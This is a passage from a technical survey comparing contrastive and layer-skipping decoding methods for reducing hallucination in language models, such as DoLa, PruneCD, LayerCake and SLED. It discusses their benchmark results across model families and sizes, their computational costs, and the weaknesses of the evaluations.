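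*The Alignment Paradox* makes a related argument about facts that seldom appear in training text, that the intermediate layers do not concentrate on the right answer, so subtracting them only adds noise. In the Qwen model where subtracting a late layer made 99% of the correct answers wrong, the true token's rank fell to 4,533.

The problem may grow with newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies early exit as a way to save computing time, and argues that better training recipes and designs have left recent models with fewer redundant layers. If each layer does more necessary work, stopping early loses more, but removing layers from the middle would also do more damage.

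### PruneCD and the removal of whole layers

PruneCD deletes a few layers and lets the remaining ones run to the end. The residual connection makes this possible, since the next layer can work without the missing update. The score is:

score(x) = log p_full(x) − λ · log p_pruned(x)

The plausibility constraint is the same as DoLa's. The search for the layers to remove takes place once, before any decoding:

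1. An existing pruning algorithm, SLEB, removes layers one after another, each time taking the one whose loss does the least harm to the prediction of ordinary web text. It stops at half of the layers.
2. The program puts all the layers back, then removes each of the layers from step 1 on its own and measures the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA.
3. The few layers whose removal lowers MC1 the most form the pruned set. In one example with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were layers 6, 7, 9 and 12.

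Step 1 narrows the search to layers whose removal still leaves the model's writing fluent. The reasoning is that a false date or surname does not make a sentence less fluent, so layers that matter for facts can be among those that matter little for fluency. Testing layers one at a time keeps the search small, since there are 35,960 ways to remove four layers from 32. But it misses interactions between layers. If two layers can each compensate for the other's removal, both would seem unnecessary for fluency when tested individually.

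The table gives scores for greedy decoding, DoLa and PruneCD, in that order. The open-ended score is the average truth score times the average information score.

| Model | TruthfulQA open-ended | TruthfulQA MC1 | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.3 / 52.6 / 79.0 | 38.6 / 38.7 / 42.8 | 67.0 / 67.3 / 67.5 | 75.4 / 73.4 / 76.6 | 77.2 / 78.2 / 81.4 |
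| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.9 / 53.4 / 60.0 | 31.0 / 33.2 / 36.1 | 52.3 / 52.3 / 53.4 | 67.0 / 68.5 / 69.9 | 66.0 / 66.4 / 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 37.6 / 51.2 / 58.1 | 26.8 / 27.3 / 27.6 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 34.2 | 59.2 / 60.4 / 61.7 | 35.9 / 36.4 / 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 59.8 / 71.2 / 77.3 | 47.1 / 44.3 / 48.1 | 65.6 / 65.5 / 66.6 | 73.7 / 71.0 / 74.3 | 51.6 / 50.5 / 54.1 |

The 42-point gain on open-ended TruthfulQA is much less impressive than it looks. A bare "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. With PruneCD, the 8B model often adds an explanation of why it is unsure, which makes the answer count as both truthful and informative. Its information score rose from 42.0 to 85.2, while its truth score rose from 88.9 to 92.8. The repetition penalty of 1.2 may have contributed, since it normally lowers the scores of words already in the prompt, and the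 prompt contains the standard refusal. If greedy decoding ran without the penalty, part of the gain comes from the penalty, for DoLa as well as PruneCD.

TruthfulQA also served for choosing the layers, so the search may have used questions that count towards the final score.

The arithmetic results have neither problem. The 8B model gained 4.25 points on GSM8K, or 56 more correct answers out of 1,319, and the gain was the same when *PruneCD* fixed λ at 0.2 for every task and chose the layers using TruthfulQA alone. With those settings, PruneCD beat greedy decoding on every reasoning and short-answer test for all three Llama models. DoLa, with its bucket also chosen using TruthfulQA, did worse than greedy decoding on GSM8K for the two smaller models. PruneCD's gains are only about half a point to a point on short factual questions, which the method is supposed to improve.

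PruneCD also differs from DoLa in the strength of its contrast. DoLa subtracts the whole log-probability of the premature layer, while PruneCD used a λ between 0.1 and 0.3 on everything except TruthfulQA. Some of PruneCD's advantage may come from this weaker contrast. The experiments also don't include SLED, so they can't show whether PruneCD or SLED is better.

### Skipping lower layers outside English

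Zhu and colleagues had proposed the same remedy a year earlier, starting from DoLa's failure in languages other than English. They ran Mistral-7B on arithmetic problems in Chinese and applied the vocabulary head to every layer's output. Where the final layer produced a Chinese character, the early exits rarely produced one before the last few layers.

The tokens that pass the plausibility constraint are then nearly all Chinese, and an early exit that favours English words gives these tokens almost no probability. Differences between these tiny probabilities determine which token is chosen, as with the unreadable layer C.

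Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three phases that Wendler and colleagues described in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). The model first processes the context, then selects a concept for the next token, and finally converts the concept into a word of the target language. Early exit cuts off the conversion. Skipping layers in the first phase preserves the conversion but gives the later layers a poorer representation of the question, which should produce fluent text that makes less sense.

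They tested this by skipping four of Mistral-7B's 32 layers at different depths and contrasting the full model with each shortened version. Over five languages, plain decoding solved an average of 33.8% of the problems. Skipping layers 8 to 11 or 12 to 15 raised this to about 39%, while skipping layers 24 to 27 left it at 33.9%.

Two rules then choose the span of layers to skip, which is always an eighth of the network:

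- The heuristic rule picks the start at random for each problem, between layer 4 and the middle of the network.
- The dynamic rule reads every layer's early exit, looks for the first sharp fall in entropy, which should mark the end of the first phase, and skips the layers just before it.

So the dynamic rule still uses early exits, but only to find a position.

The next table gives average accuracy for plain decoding, DoLa, the heuristic rule and the dynamic rule. MGSM has 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages, including English. The English column averages three tests: GSM8K, GSM-PLUS (a harder variant of GSM8K) and AQuA (algebra questions).

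| Model | MGSM | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 / 24.9 / 29.2 / 28.7 | 36.9 / 36.9 / 40.6 / 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 10.3 / 5.8 / 11.8 / 12.0 | 17.1 / 10.6 / 19.6 / 20.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 14.6 / 14.8 / 16.1 / 15.9 | 20.5 / 21.8 / 23.0 / 23.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 38.5 / 37.9 / 42.7 / 40.7 | 44.6 / 41.3 / 45.9 / 44.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 15.5 / 15.7 / 17.5 / 17.7 | 24.1 / 25.5 / 26.0 / 28.0 |

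Layer skipping beats DoLa in English too, so language mismatch cannot be the only reason early exits do badly. But with the heuristic rule, LLaMA-3-8B's English average rose only because of an 8.7-point gain on AQuA, which has 254 questions. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points on GSM8K and by 2.8 on GSM-PLUS, which has 8,651 problems.

The random rule beat the dynamic one on MGSM in three of the five models, which suggests that the exact span does not matter much as long as it lies in the lower half. *PruneCD* later compared its searched layers with Zhu and colleagues' method, with the same number of skipped layers and the same contrast strength. The searched layers scored only 0.1 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.6 higher on StrategyQA with the 8B Llama model, and between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher with the 1B model. On StrategyQA, both methods scored slightly below greedy decoding with the 8B model.

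Zhu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of early exit against layer removal. In an ablation, they kept the start of the skipped span but also dropped every layer above it, which turns the weaker prediction back into an early exit. On MGSM with Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 24.3% with the heuristic rule and from 28.7% to 22.9% with the dynamic one, leaving both slightly below plain decoding. (The published average for the ablated heuristic version is 26.7%, but its 11 language scores average 24.3%.) If the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the upper layers account for the entire gain, and a gentler contrast alone would not have made the early exit work. The ablation covers only one model and one benchmark, but it addresses a question that PruneCD's comparison with DoLa leaves open because the two methods used different values of λ.

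### LayerCake and the blocking of attention

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every layer and stops the model from attending to certain tokens. It sorts the text's tokens into three types: punctuation, which includes the marker that opens every text; conceptual tokens, which are mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers; and functional tokens, which are words like "what", "is" and "the".

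In LLaMA-2-7B, the first token of an answer attends mostly to punctuation in layers 0 to 4. Attention then moves to the conceptual tokens in layers 5 to 16, and functional tokens get little at any depth. LayerCake interferes at these two stages:

1. In one copy of the model, it blocks attention to any punctuation token that gets more than 10% of the attention in layers 0 to 4.
2. In another copy, it blocks attention to all conceptual tokens in those of layers 5 to 16 where they together get more than 5% of the attention.
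3. It contrasts the untouched model with each copy and averages the two results.

Blocking means setting a token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its share becomes zero and the other tokens divide it among themselves. The average works out as:

score(x) = (1 + α) · log p(x) − ½ log p_punct(x) − ½ log p_concept(x)

Here α gives the original prediction some extra weight. In one example, when asked which sport is most popular in Japan, the untouched model answers baseball and the disturbed one answers sumo. The contrast requires a plausible but wrong answer like sumo to subtract, which a flat early-exit prediction cannot provide.

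The table lists scores in the order greedy / DoLa / SLED / LayerCake. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short scene. The FACTOR column gives scores on a small expert-written set.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | StrategyQA | HellaSwag | FACTOR expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 34.2 / 33.4 / 35.1 / 37.7 | 61.0 / 60.6 / 61.3 / 62.5 | 75.7 / 74.6 / 67.8 / 80.3 | 63.6 / 47.0 / 52.5 / 67.4 |
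| LLaMA-2-13B | 34.7 / 29.9 / 35.2 / 39.0 | 66.1 / 65.6 / 66.8 / 69.5 | 79.1 / 49.2 / 71.7 / 83.1 | 67.8 / 44.9 / 64.8 / 71.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 34.7 / 34.2 / 36.0 / 40.1 | 67.9 / 67.4 / 67.6 / 70.7 | 79.7 / 79.7 / 73.1 / 84.0 | 67.0 / 55.5 / 64.0 / 75.0 |

LayerCake scores highest in every comparison, but its gain over greedy decoding is a better guide than its lead over the other methods, because DoLa's 30-point fall on HellaSwag with LLaMA-2-13B looks like the result of a bad choice of bucket or some other fault in the setup. The FACTOR set has only 236 examples, so the gains there amount to 9, 9 and 19 more correct answers. HellaSwag has about 10,000 examples, so gains of around four points there are not due to chance.

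LLaMA-2-7B also gained 10.0 points on TriviaQA, from 41.1% to 51.1%, compared with 1.2 points for SLED. This is far more than any other training-free method in this family has gained on short factual questions, and nobody seems to have reproduced it. The sample answers are numbered lists, so part of the gain may come from a change in answer format.

The ablation on LLaMA-2-7B shows how sensitive the method is to depth. Its MC1 scores are measured with one type of token blocked, and the greedy decoding baseline is 34.2.

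| Layers | Conceptual tokens blocked | Punctuation blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| 5 to 16 | 37.7 | 32.3 |
| 17 to 27 | 29.5 | 24.2 |
| 28 to 31 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| All | 33.7 | 29.8 |

Only the two combinations that LayerCake uses beat greedy decoding. The attention pattern predicted both of them, which supports the reasoning behind the method. But someone has to find the layer ranges for every new model by looking at its attention. For LLaMA-2-13B, the second range runs from layer 5 to 25. Blocking conceptual tokens alone reaches the full method's MC1 score of 37.7. The punctuation copy mainly improves MC2, from 62.9 to 66.7.

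### What an extra pass costs

All three methods assume that a good weaker prediction has to come from a network that runs to its final layer, but they impair that network in different ways. PruneCD looks for layers that hold facts and prunes them, Zhu and colleagues disrupt the model's understanding of the context wherever it occurs, and LayerCake blocks the model's access to the words of the question. DoLa assumes that an early layer already provides the weaker prediction, so it needs no second pass.

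| Method | Extra work for each token | Measured increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa | One use of the vocabulary head per candidate layer | 16% |
| PruneCD | A second pass without the pruned layers | 6% |
| Layer skipping | A second pass without an eighth of the layers | Not measured |
| LayerCake | Two more passes through all layers | Not measured |

The two measurements come from *PruneCD*, which timed Llama models on TruthfulQA with an A100 processor. Greedy decoding produced 35.8 tokens per second, DoLa 30.8 and PruneCD 33.7. PruneCD's second pass slows decoding less than DoLa's few early exits because the program runs the full and pruned models side by side as a batch of two. With a single user, a graphics processor spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and each fetch can be used for both models.

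This advantage shrinks on a busy server. When the processor handles many prompts at once, arithmetic limits its speed, and a second pass through 28 of 32 layers could cut the number of users it can serve by almost half. The second copy also stores its own record of the earlier tokens, and *PruneCD* acknowledges that memory use could become noticeable with very large batches.

The two copies are identical up to the first missing layer, so a program could run those shared layers once. With layers 6, 7, 9 and 12 removed, only 22 layers need a second run. LayerCake would save less this way because its punctuation copy differs from layer 0 onward. It also needs individual attention weights, which the fastest attention software does not keep.

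### Bypassing the last layers

The methods described so far rely on the final layer's prediction and contrast it with a worse one. Das and colleagues trusted that prediction less and extended the layers' trends past the end of the network. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper is Not Always Better*, instead step back from the last layer. In their account, early layers produce a rough prediction, the middle layers refine it, and the last layers can disturb it by pulling it towards generic words or words that the final stages of training rewarded.

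Confident Decoding picks one layer near the end and takes the next token from that layer's prediction instead of the last layer's. It does not contrast layers. It chooses the layer by searching backward from the end, using entropy to find where the model is most confident.

They treat this as an optimal stopping problem, which means deciding when to end a search without seeing what lies ahead. Each step back to an earlier layer removes some of the late disturbance but makes the prediction less readable, because the vocabulary head fits the last layer best. They prove a limit on how much worse the chosen layer can be than the ideal one. The proof assumes that the reading error is bounded and that the late disturbance is the dominant effect. The second assumption is close to the disputed claim, so the proof shows that the search is sensible if the diagnosis is right.

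*Deeper is Not Always Better* tests its method on much newer models than most work on layer contrast, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss. Its largest reported gains are 9.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 6.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The method needs no second pass, adds less than 2% to the running time and uses no extra memory, so it is far easier to deploy than LayerCake.

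DeLask, from Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, weakens suspicious layers instead of leaving them out. For each layer from the middle of the network to just before the end, it computes how the early-exit probabilities changed there and compares this with the change at the layer before. A clearly negative cosine similarity means that the layer is undoing what the previous one did. DeLask then blends the two hidden states:

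h(j) ← a · h(j) + (1 − a) · h(j−1), with a = sigmoid(β · cosine)

The formula is meant to lower a as the reversal gets stronger, but at the best setting, β = 0.01, a barely changes. The cosine lies between −1 and −0.15 for every layer that triggers the rule, which puts a between 0.497 and 0.500, so in practice DeLask halves the layer's update each time.

The gains over plain decoding are small but fairly consistent. On LLaMA-3-8B, MC1 rose from 39.7 to 41.7, TriviaQA from 71.6 to 72.7 and GSM8K from 54.9 to 55.4, while DoLa lowered all three. Starting the procedure at layer 4 instead of layer 16 cut GSM8K to 37.2. This fits the work on layer removal, since interfering with the lower layers makes a model worse, and PruneCD and the method of Zhu and colleagues both need a worse model to subtract.

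*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) provides evidence against bypassing the last layers. Deng tracked the preference between a right and a wrong answer through the layers of 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way up, the models tended to commit temporarily to the wrong answer, and only the late layers corrected it. Moving activations from one run of the model into another confirmed that the effect was causal. A search for the most confident layer could therefore choose one that favors the wrong answer if it went back too far. Confident Decoding stays near the last layer, and in a 32-layer model the range where these errors occur would end at about layer 29, so the two findings can both be true.

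Reading an answer from a layer works only if the layer ranks the right answer highest, whereas subtracting a layer helps when it ranks a wrong answer highly. In the invented example, layer B already ranks Olympia highest, so reading the answer from B gives the right capital, but subtracting B makes DoLa give a wrong one. The wrong answers that Deng found in the middle layers would therefore be useful to subtract, provided that the vocabulary head can decode them.

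## How results change with model family, size and depth

DoLa's usual settings come from experiments on the first LLaMA models, where upper layers worked best for TruthfulQA's short answers and lower layers for FACTOR's long sentences. Later tests on other models often contradict this pattern, and on some models the method lowers accuracy sharply. Tied embeddings, which make layer 0 useless for the contrast, probably cause part of this drop, but they cannot explain every case.

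### The best bucket in eleven models

The table shows which candidate layers did best in validation with DoLa's rule. The first five rows come from Chuang and colleagues, and the other six come from Sakai and colleagues. Sakai and colleagues also found the same buckets as the original paper for the four LLaMA models.

| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | FACTOR | Upper for short, lower for long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
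| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 16–31 | 0–15 | Yes |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 | 20–39 | 0–19 | Yes |
| LLaMA-33B | 60 | 40–59 | 0–19 | Yes |
| LLaMA-65B | 80 | 60–79 | 0–19 | Yes |
| MPT-7B | 32 | 24–31 | 2–7 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0–15 | 0–15 | No, lower for both |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 14–27 | 14–27 | No, upper for both |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–15 | 16–31 | No, reversed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 2–13 | 2–13 | No, lower for both |
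| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2–13 | 2–13 | No, lower for both |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 16–31 | 0–15 | Yes |

Outside the original LLaMA family, the pattern holds only for MPT-7B, an early open model from MosaicML, and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Llama-3.1-8B fits the answer-length explanation least well. The two tests are the same for every model, so if length determined the best layers, the order should not reverse.

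In some newer models, both halves of the network score about the same, so chance may decide which bucket wins. On FACTOR's Wikipedia set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.4% both with DoLa and the upper half and with the Attention-JSD rule and the lower half. Mistral-7B scored 64.6% with DoLa and the lower half, and 64.4% with the lowest-entropy attention rule and the upper half, a difference of about six examples. These comparisons change the rule as well as the bucket, but they fit Da Silva and colleagues' finding that the bucket had little effect in ten models.

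It is also unclear whether a layer's number or its relative depth matters more. The first 20 layers are half of LLaMA-13B but a quarter of LLaMA-65B. MPT-7B has as many layers as LLaMA-7B, but Chuang and colleagues divided it into four buckets instead of two. If deeper models mostly spread similar computations over more layers, relative depth should transfer better between models, but a fair test would need buckets that cover the same fraction of each network.

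Even within one model, a single depth may not suit every input. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes a method for models that process images. For each input, the method looks for the layer after which text-based expectations start to override the image. Replacing this search with a fixed layer at 75% of the network's depth lowered accuracy in LLaVA-1.6.

### Why tied embeddings rule out layer 0

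LLaMA-7B uses separate weights for its input word vectors and its vocabulary head. Models with tied embeddings use one set of weights for both, which saves memory, especially in small models with large vocabularies.

With tied embeddings, the logit of token x is the dot product of its word vector e(x) and the hidden state h. At layer 0, h is just the word vector of the latest token t, apart from any rescaling:

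logit(x) = e(x) · h = e(x) · e(t)

The dot product of token t's vector with itself is its squared length, which is usually larger than its dot product with any other vector. The early exit therefore predicts the token the model has just read. After "The capital of Washington State is", it predicts another "is". Chuang and colleagues describe the operation as similar to an identity mapping and excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B for this reason.

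If layer 0 stays among the candidates, the Jensen–Shannon rule is very likely to choose it. In the invented example, layer 0 would give "is" nearly all its probability, and the final layer would give it almost none. The two distributions would barely overlap, so their divergence would be close to the maximum of 0.693.

As with the unreadable layer C, the tiny probabilities that layer 0 assigns to the two cities then determine the answer. The city whose word vector is less similar to that of "is" gets the advantage, regardless of which one is the capital.

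### The conflicting results for Gemma-7B

Two papers report opposite effects of DoLa on Gemma-7B, an open-weight Google model with tied embeddings. The table compares results on FACTOR's Wikipedia set for models with tied embeddings.

| Model | Source | Layer 0 a candidate? | Plain decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | Chuang and colleagues | No | 59.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sakai and colleagues | No | 56.5 | 61.6 |
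| Gemma-7B | Sakai and colleagues | No | 60.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sakai and colleagues | No | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-7B | Zhang and colleagues | Presumably | 60.4 | 36.1 |
| Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | Presumably | 50.9 | 32.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Chuang and colleagues | Not stated | 31.6 | 20.9 |

The two Gemma-7B experiments start from almost the same score but end 27 points apart. Their TruthfulQA results also conflict, with MC1 falling from 31.6 to 25.2 in one paper and rising from 31.5 to 36.8 in the other. Zhang and colleagues made every preceding layer a candidate, while Sakai and colleagues excluded layer 0 from models with tied embeddings.

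Layer 0 is the most likely cause of the conflict, but this is an inference, since neither paper ran DoLa on Gemma-7B both with and without layer 0. Sakai and colleagues used validation to select layers 14 to 27 for their run, which excluded all the lower layers, not just layer 0, and any of those could have caused the loss.

Another of their results makes the other lower layers a less likely cause. The lowest-entropy attention rule chose among layers 2 to 13 of the same model and scored 63.2%, almost the same as DoLa with the upper half. So those layers seem safe to subtract, unless the Jensen–Shannon rule picks much worse ones from the same range. Running DoLa on every layer except layer 0 would settle the question.

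Using every layer as a candidate can also hurt models with separate embeddings. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DoLa lowered the FACTOR score of LLaMA-2-13B from 63.7% to 57.1% and that of LLaMA-2-70B from 72.8% to 61.9%. The two Gemma models lost more, 18 and 24 points, so tied embeddings probably add to a more general problem with large candidate sets.

Excluding layer 0 does not always prevent losses either. Gemma-2-2B's score fell by 12 points on the Wikipedia set and from 67.7% to 46.5% on the news set. All three attention rules also lowered its scores, including one that used only the upper half of the network, so a poor choice of bucket probably does not explain the drop. On TruthfulQA, however, DoLa raised the same model's MC1 from 27.1 to 34.3.

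One possible cause is that Gemma 2 squeezes its final logits to between −30 and 30 after the vocabulary head. A program that applies only the head to the earlier layers would skip this step and compare logits on different scales. I don't know whether that happened here, but a method that reads predictions from intermediate layers can easily break when a new model family changes the last few operations.

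### Larger models gain less on FACTOR

The original LLaMA models show the effect of size best because they share a design and training approach. The table shows the change in percentage points from plain decoding to DoLa.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | +13.9 | +12.2 | +17.4 | +14.4 |
| FACTOR Wikipedia, Chuang and colleagues | +3.6 | +3.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
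| FACTOR Wikipedia, Sakai and colleagues | +3.8 | +3.7 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| FACTOR news, Chuang and colleagues | +3.7 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| FACTOR news, Sakai and colleagues | +3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| StrategyQA | +4.0 | +1.0 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| GSM8K | −0.3 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +2.8 |

On the Wikipedia set, the gain nearly disappears as the models grow. Larger models make fewer mistakes with plain decoding, but this explains only part of the decline, since LLaMA-65B still gets 28% of the examples wrong, compared with 41% for LLaMA-7B. The gain from a fixed premature layer also shrinks, but less, from 4.1 points at 7B to 1.3 at 65B.

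Other families follow the same trend on this test when every layer is a candidate. DoLa raised LLaMA-3-8B's score by 3.7 points but lowered LLaMA-3-70B's by 1.2. It raised LLaMA-2-7B's score by 4.3 points but lowered the 13B model's by 6.6 and the 70B model's by 10.9. Larger models have more layers, so the rule has more chances to select a bad one. This can explain at most part of the trend, because the original LLaMA models had only eight to ten candidates each.

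The two papers report opposite effects of DoLa on LLaMA-65B. Chuang and colleagues (2023) report a rise from 72.2% to 72.4%, while Sakai and colleagues (2026) report a fall from 72.1% to 70.4%, a loss of about 51 examples. Both used layers 0 to 19. Sakai and colleagues rounded the model's weights to 8 bits, which could disturb the contrast, but they also did this with LLaMA-33B and almost reproduced the original gain. The safest reading is that DoLa has little effect on the largest model in this test.

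GSM8K shows the opposite trend, with larger gains in larger models. LLaMA-7B gains nothing, perhaps because a model needs some skill at arithmetic before a better choice of words can change its final answer. Whether DoLa works better or worse with size therefore depends on the test.

Chuang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the grammar and coherence of answers to 80 chatbot questions on a ten-point scale, ignoring whether the answers were true. DoLa raised the average from 6.4 to 7.0 at 7B, from 7.1 to 8.0 at 13B and from 6.9 to 7.8 at 33B, and left it at 8.0 at 65B. This is some evidence that the contrast does not make ordinary answers from these models less fluent.

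#### GPT-2 and the supposed minimum size

The main evidence that DoLa needs a large model comes from GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters. DoLa lowered its score from 41.0% to 22.2% on FACTOR's news set and from 31.6% to 20.9% on the Wikipedia set. On TruthfulQA, MC3 fell from 20.0 to 16.4, and MC1 and MC2 each fell by about half a point. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

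That conjecture would explain why the contrast brings no benefit, but not why both FACTOR scores fall below the 25% expected from guessing. With nearly 3,000 Wikipedia examples, 20.9% is too low to be chance, so the contrast must systematically favour false sentences. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so including layer 0 among the candidate layers could explain much of the loss in accuracy, but the appendix on GPT-2 does not list the candidates.

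Gera and colleagues improved the same GPT-2 model by contrasting its last layer with a middle layer that had its own trained output head, which suggests that its layers do differ enough for contrast to help. The small model may need a more readable early prediction rather than more parameters.

Other small models do gain from DoLa. With layer 0 excluded, Llama-3.2-3B gained 5.1 points on the Wikipedia set, more than any of the original LLaMA models did. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained 3.9 points on each set. If DoLa needs a minimum model size, it is probably well below that of LLaMA-7B.

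### More truth in some models, fewer refusals in others

Similar gains on open-ended TruthfulQA can come from different changes in the answers, so the next table shows the shares of truthful and informative answers separately. The LLaMA figures come from Chuang and colleagues, and the rest from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who used a different judge.

| Model | Truthful, plain / DoLa | Informative, plain / DoLa |
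|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 / 42.1 | 96.3 / 98.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 / 48.8 | 93.6 / 94.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 / 56.4 | 69.0 / 92.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 / 54.3 | 84.5 / 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0 / 46.8 | 66.6 / 87.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.4 / 66.2 | 64.9 / 78.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.1 / 61.4 | 51.9 / 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.0 / 53.9 | 79.9 / 83.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 64.3 / 59.2 | 87.3 / 81.8 |

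In the two smaller LLaMA models, DoLa mainly makes the answers more truthful. LLaMA-33B has the largest combined gain of the four models, but its answers become less truthful. Its combined score rises only because it declines to comment on fewer questions, 8.2% instead of 38.1%.

Most of the newer models resemble the larger LLaMA models in this respect. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B start with informative scores between 52% and 67%, and DoLa raises their combined scores by 13 to 14 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite starts at 80% and gains 2 points, and GLM-4-9B starts at 87% and loses 8. A newer model's rate of uninformative answers may predict its gain better than its family or size, but five models are too few to establish a rule.

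The ranking of models changes on LongFact's long answers. DoLa lowered the combined measure of precision and recall by 4.0 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.3 in Mistral-7B, two of the models that gained most on TruthfulQA. It raised the measure by 0.7 in GLM-4-9B, which lost the most on TruthfulQA. With only 120 prompts, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but a gain on TruthfulQA does not guarantee better long answers from the same model.

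The amount by which DoLa slows decoding also varies between families. The slowdown was 2% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 13% in Mistral-7B, 33% in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Gemma-2-9B and 56% in GLM-4-9B. Vocabulary size is probably part of the reason, since Mistral's vocabulary has about 33,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3.1 and 256,000 for Gemma 2.

### SLED on LLaMA-3, Mixtral and Gemma

SLED gives steadier results across model families. It combines all the early layers and limits how much they can change the final logits. The table lists Zhang and colleagues' scores for plain decoding, DoLa with every layer as a candidate, and SLED, in that order.

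| Model | FACTOR Wikipedia | TruthfulQA MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 64.3 / 68.0 / 68.7 | 33.8 / 33.3 / 35.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B Instruct | 59.5 / 61.1 / 67.2 | 38.9 / 35.9 / 42.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 78.7 / 77.6 / 80.8 | 35.6 / 33.3 / 37.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B Instruct | 74.0 / 71.5 / 76.9 | 44.8 / 38.4 / 48.4 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 71.4 / 58.3 / 74.9 | 35.1 / 32.4 / 35.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B Instruct | 70.5 / 56.2 / 75.6 | 37.9 / 32.2 / 41.7 |
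| Gemma-2B | 50.9 / 32.9 / 57.1 | 23.4 / 26.1 / 25.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 60.4 / 36.1 / 65.6 | 31.6 / 25.2 / 32.3 |

SLED improves both FACTOR and MC1 scores in all eight models. But most of its FACTOR gain on LLaMA-2 seems to come from the very low score it gives to tokens outside the top few. That step doesn't depend on the early layers, so it could work equally well in a model whose early exits are unreadable. The smaller MC1 gains are therefore better evidence that the contrast itself works in other model families.

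SLED seems to help more when a model has had instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant. It raised MC1 by 1.4 points for the base LLaMA-3-8B and 3.3 for the instruction-tuned version, by 2.0 and 3.6 for LLaMA-3-70B, and by 0.7 and 3.8 for Mixtral. The three LLaMA-2 pairs show smaller differences in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the gains are larger after instruction tuning.

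In Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has eight sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through two of them. DoLa lowered Mixtral's FACTOR score by 13 points, probably more because all layers were candidates than because of the mixture-of-experts design. LLaMA-2-70B, which has no experts, lost nearly as much with the same kind of candidate set. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, another mixture-of-experts model, gained slightly from DoLa on two tests and lost on a third. Confirming the cause would require running Mixtral with a restricted bucket.

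### FLAN-T5 and its unstable layers

All the models above generate text with a single stack of layers. FLAN-T5, an older Google family, has two stacks, an encoder that reads the whole prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, using the encoder's output at every layer. Each decoder layer can bring in new information from the prompt, so the prediction does not necessarily get steadily closer to its final form.

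*Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* tested DoLa on four sizes of FLAN-T5 with IFEval. This benchmark measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as ending with a required phrase, rather than whether its answers are factually accurate.

| Model | Decoder layers | Plain decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Small | 8 | 20.4 | 22.9 |
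| FLAN-T5-Base | 12 | 26.4 | 23.0 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | 24 | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 24 | 28.8 | 25.3 |

Only the smallest model gained, which is another reason to doubt that a model simply has to be above a minimum size to benefit. Depth doesn't explain the results either, since the two 24-layer models' losses differ by more than three points.

In one example from FLAN-T5-Large, the answer had to include the word "lacking". The word ranked 192nd at layer 2, 5,585th at layer 8, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the final layer. DoLa's contrast moved it to first. The divergence from the final layer grew from 0.0016 at layer 2 to 0.0266 at layer 22. The Jensen–Shannon rule would therefore choose the last candidate here, whereas in LLaMA-7B it usually chooses the first in its bucket.

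In another example, FLAN-T5-XL was asked to write a blog post ending with "Naomi thanks you for reading." With plain decoding, it wrote only that sentence and passed the check. With DoLa, it wrote a short post about the environment but left out the ending, so it failed. But GPT-4 rated the DoLa answer higher, at 7.5 against 5.5. Some of the lost points on IFEval may therefore come from fuller answers that break a formal rule.

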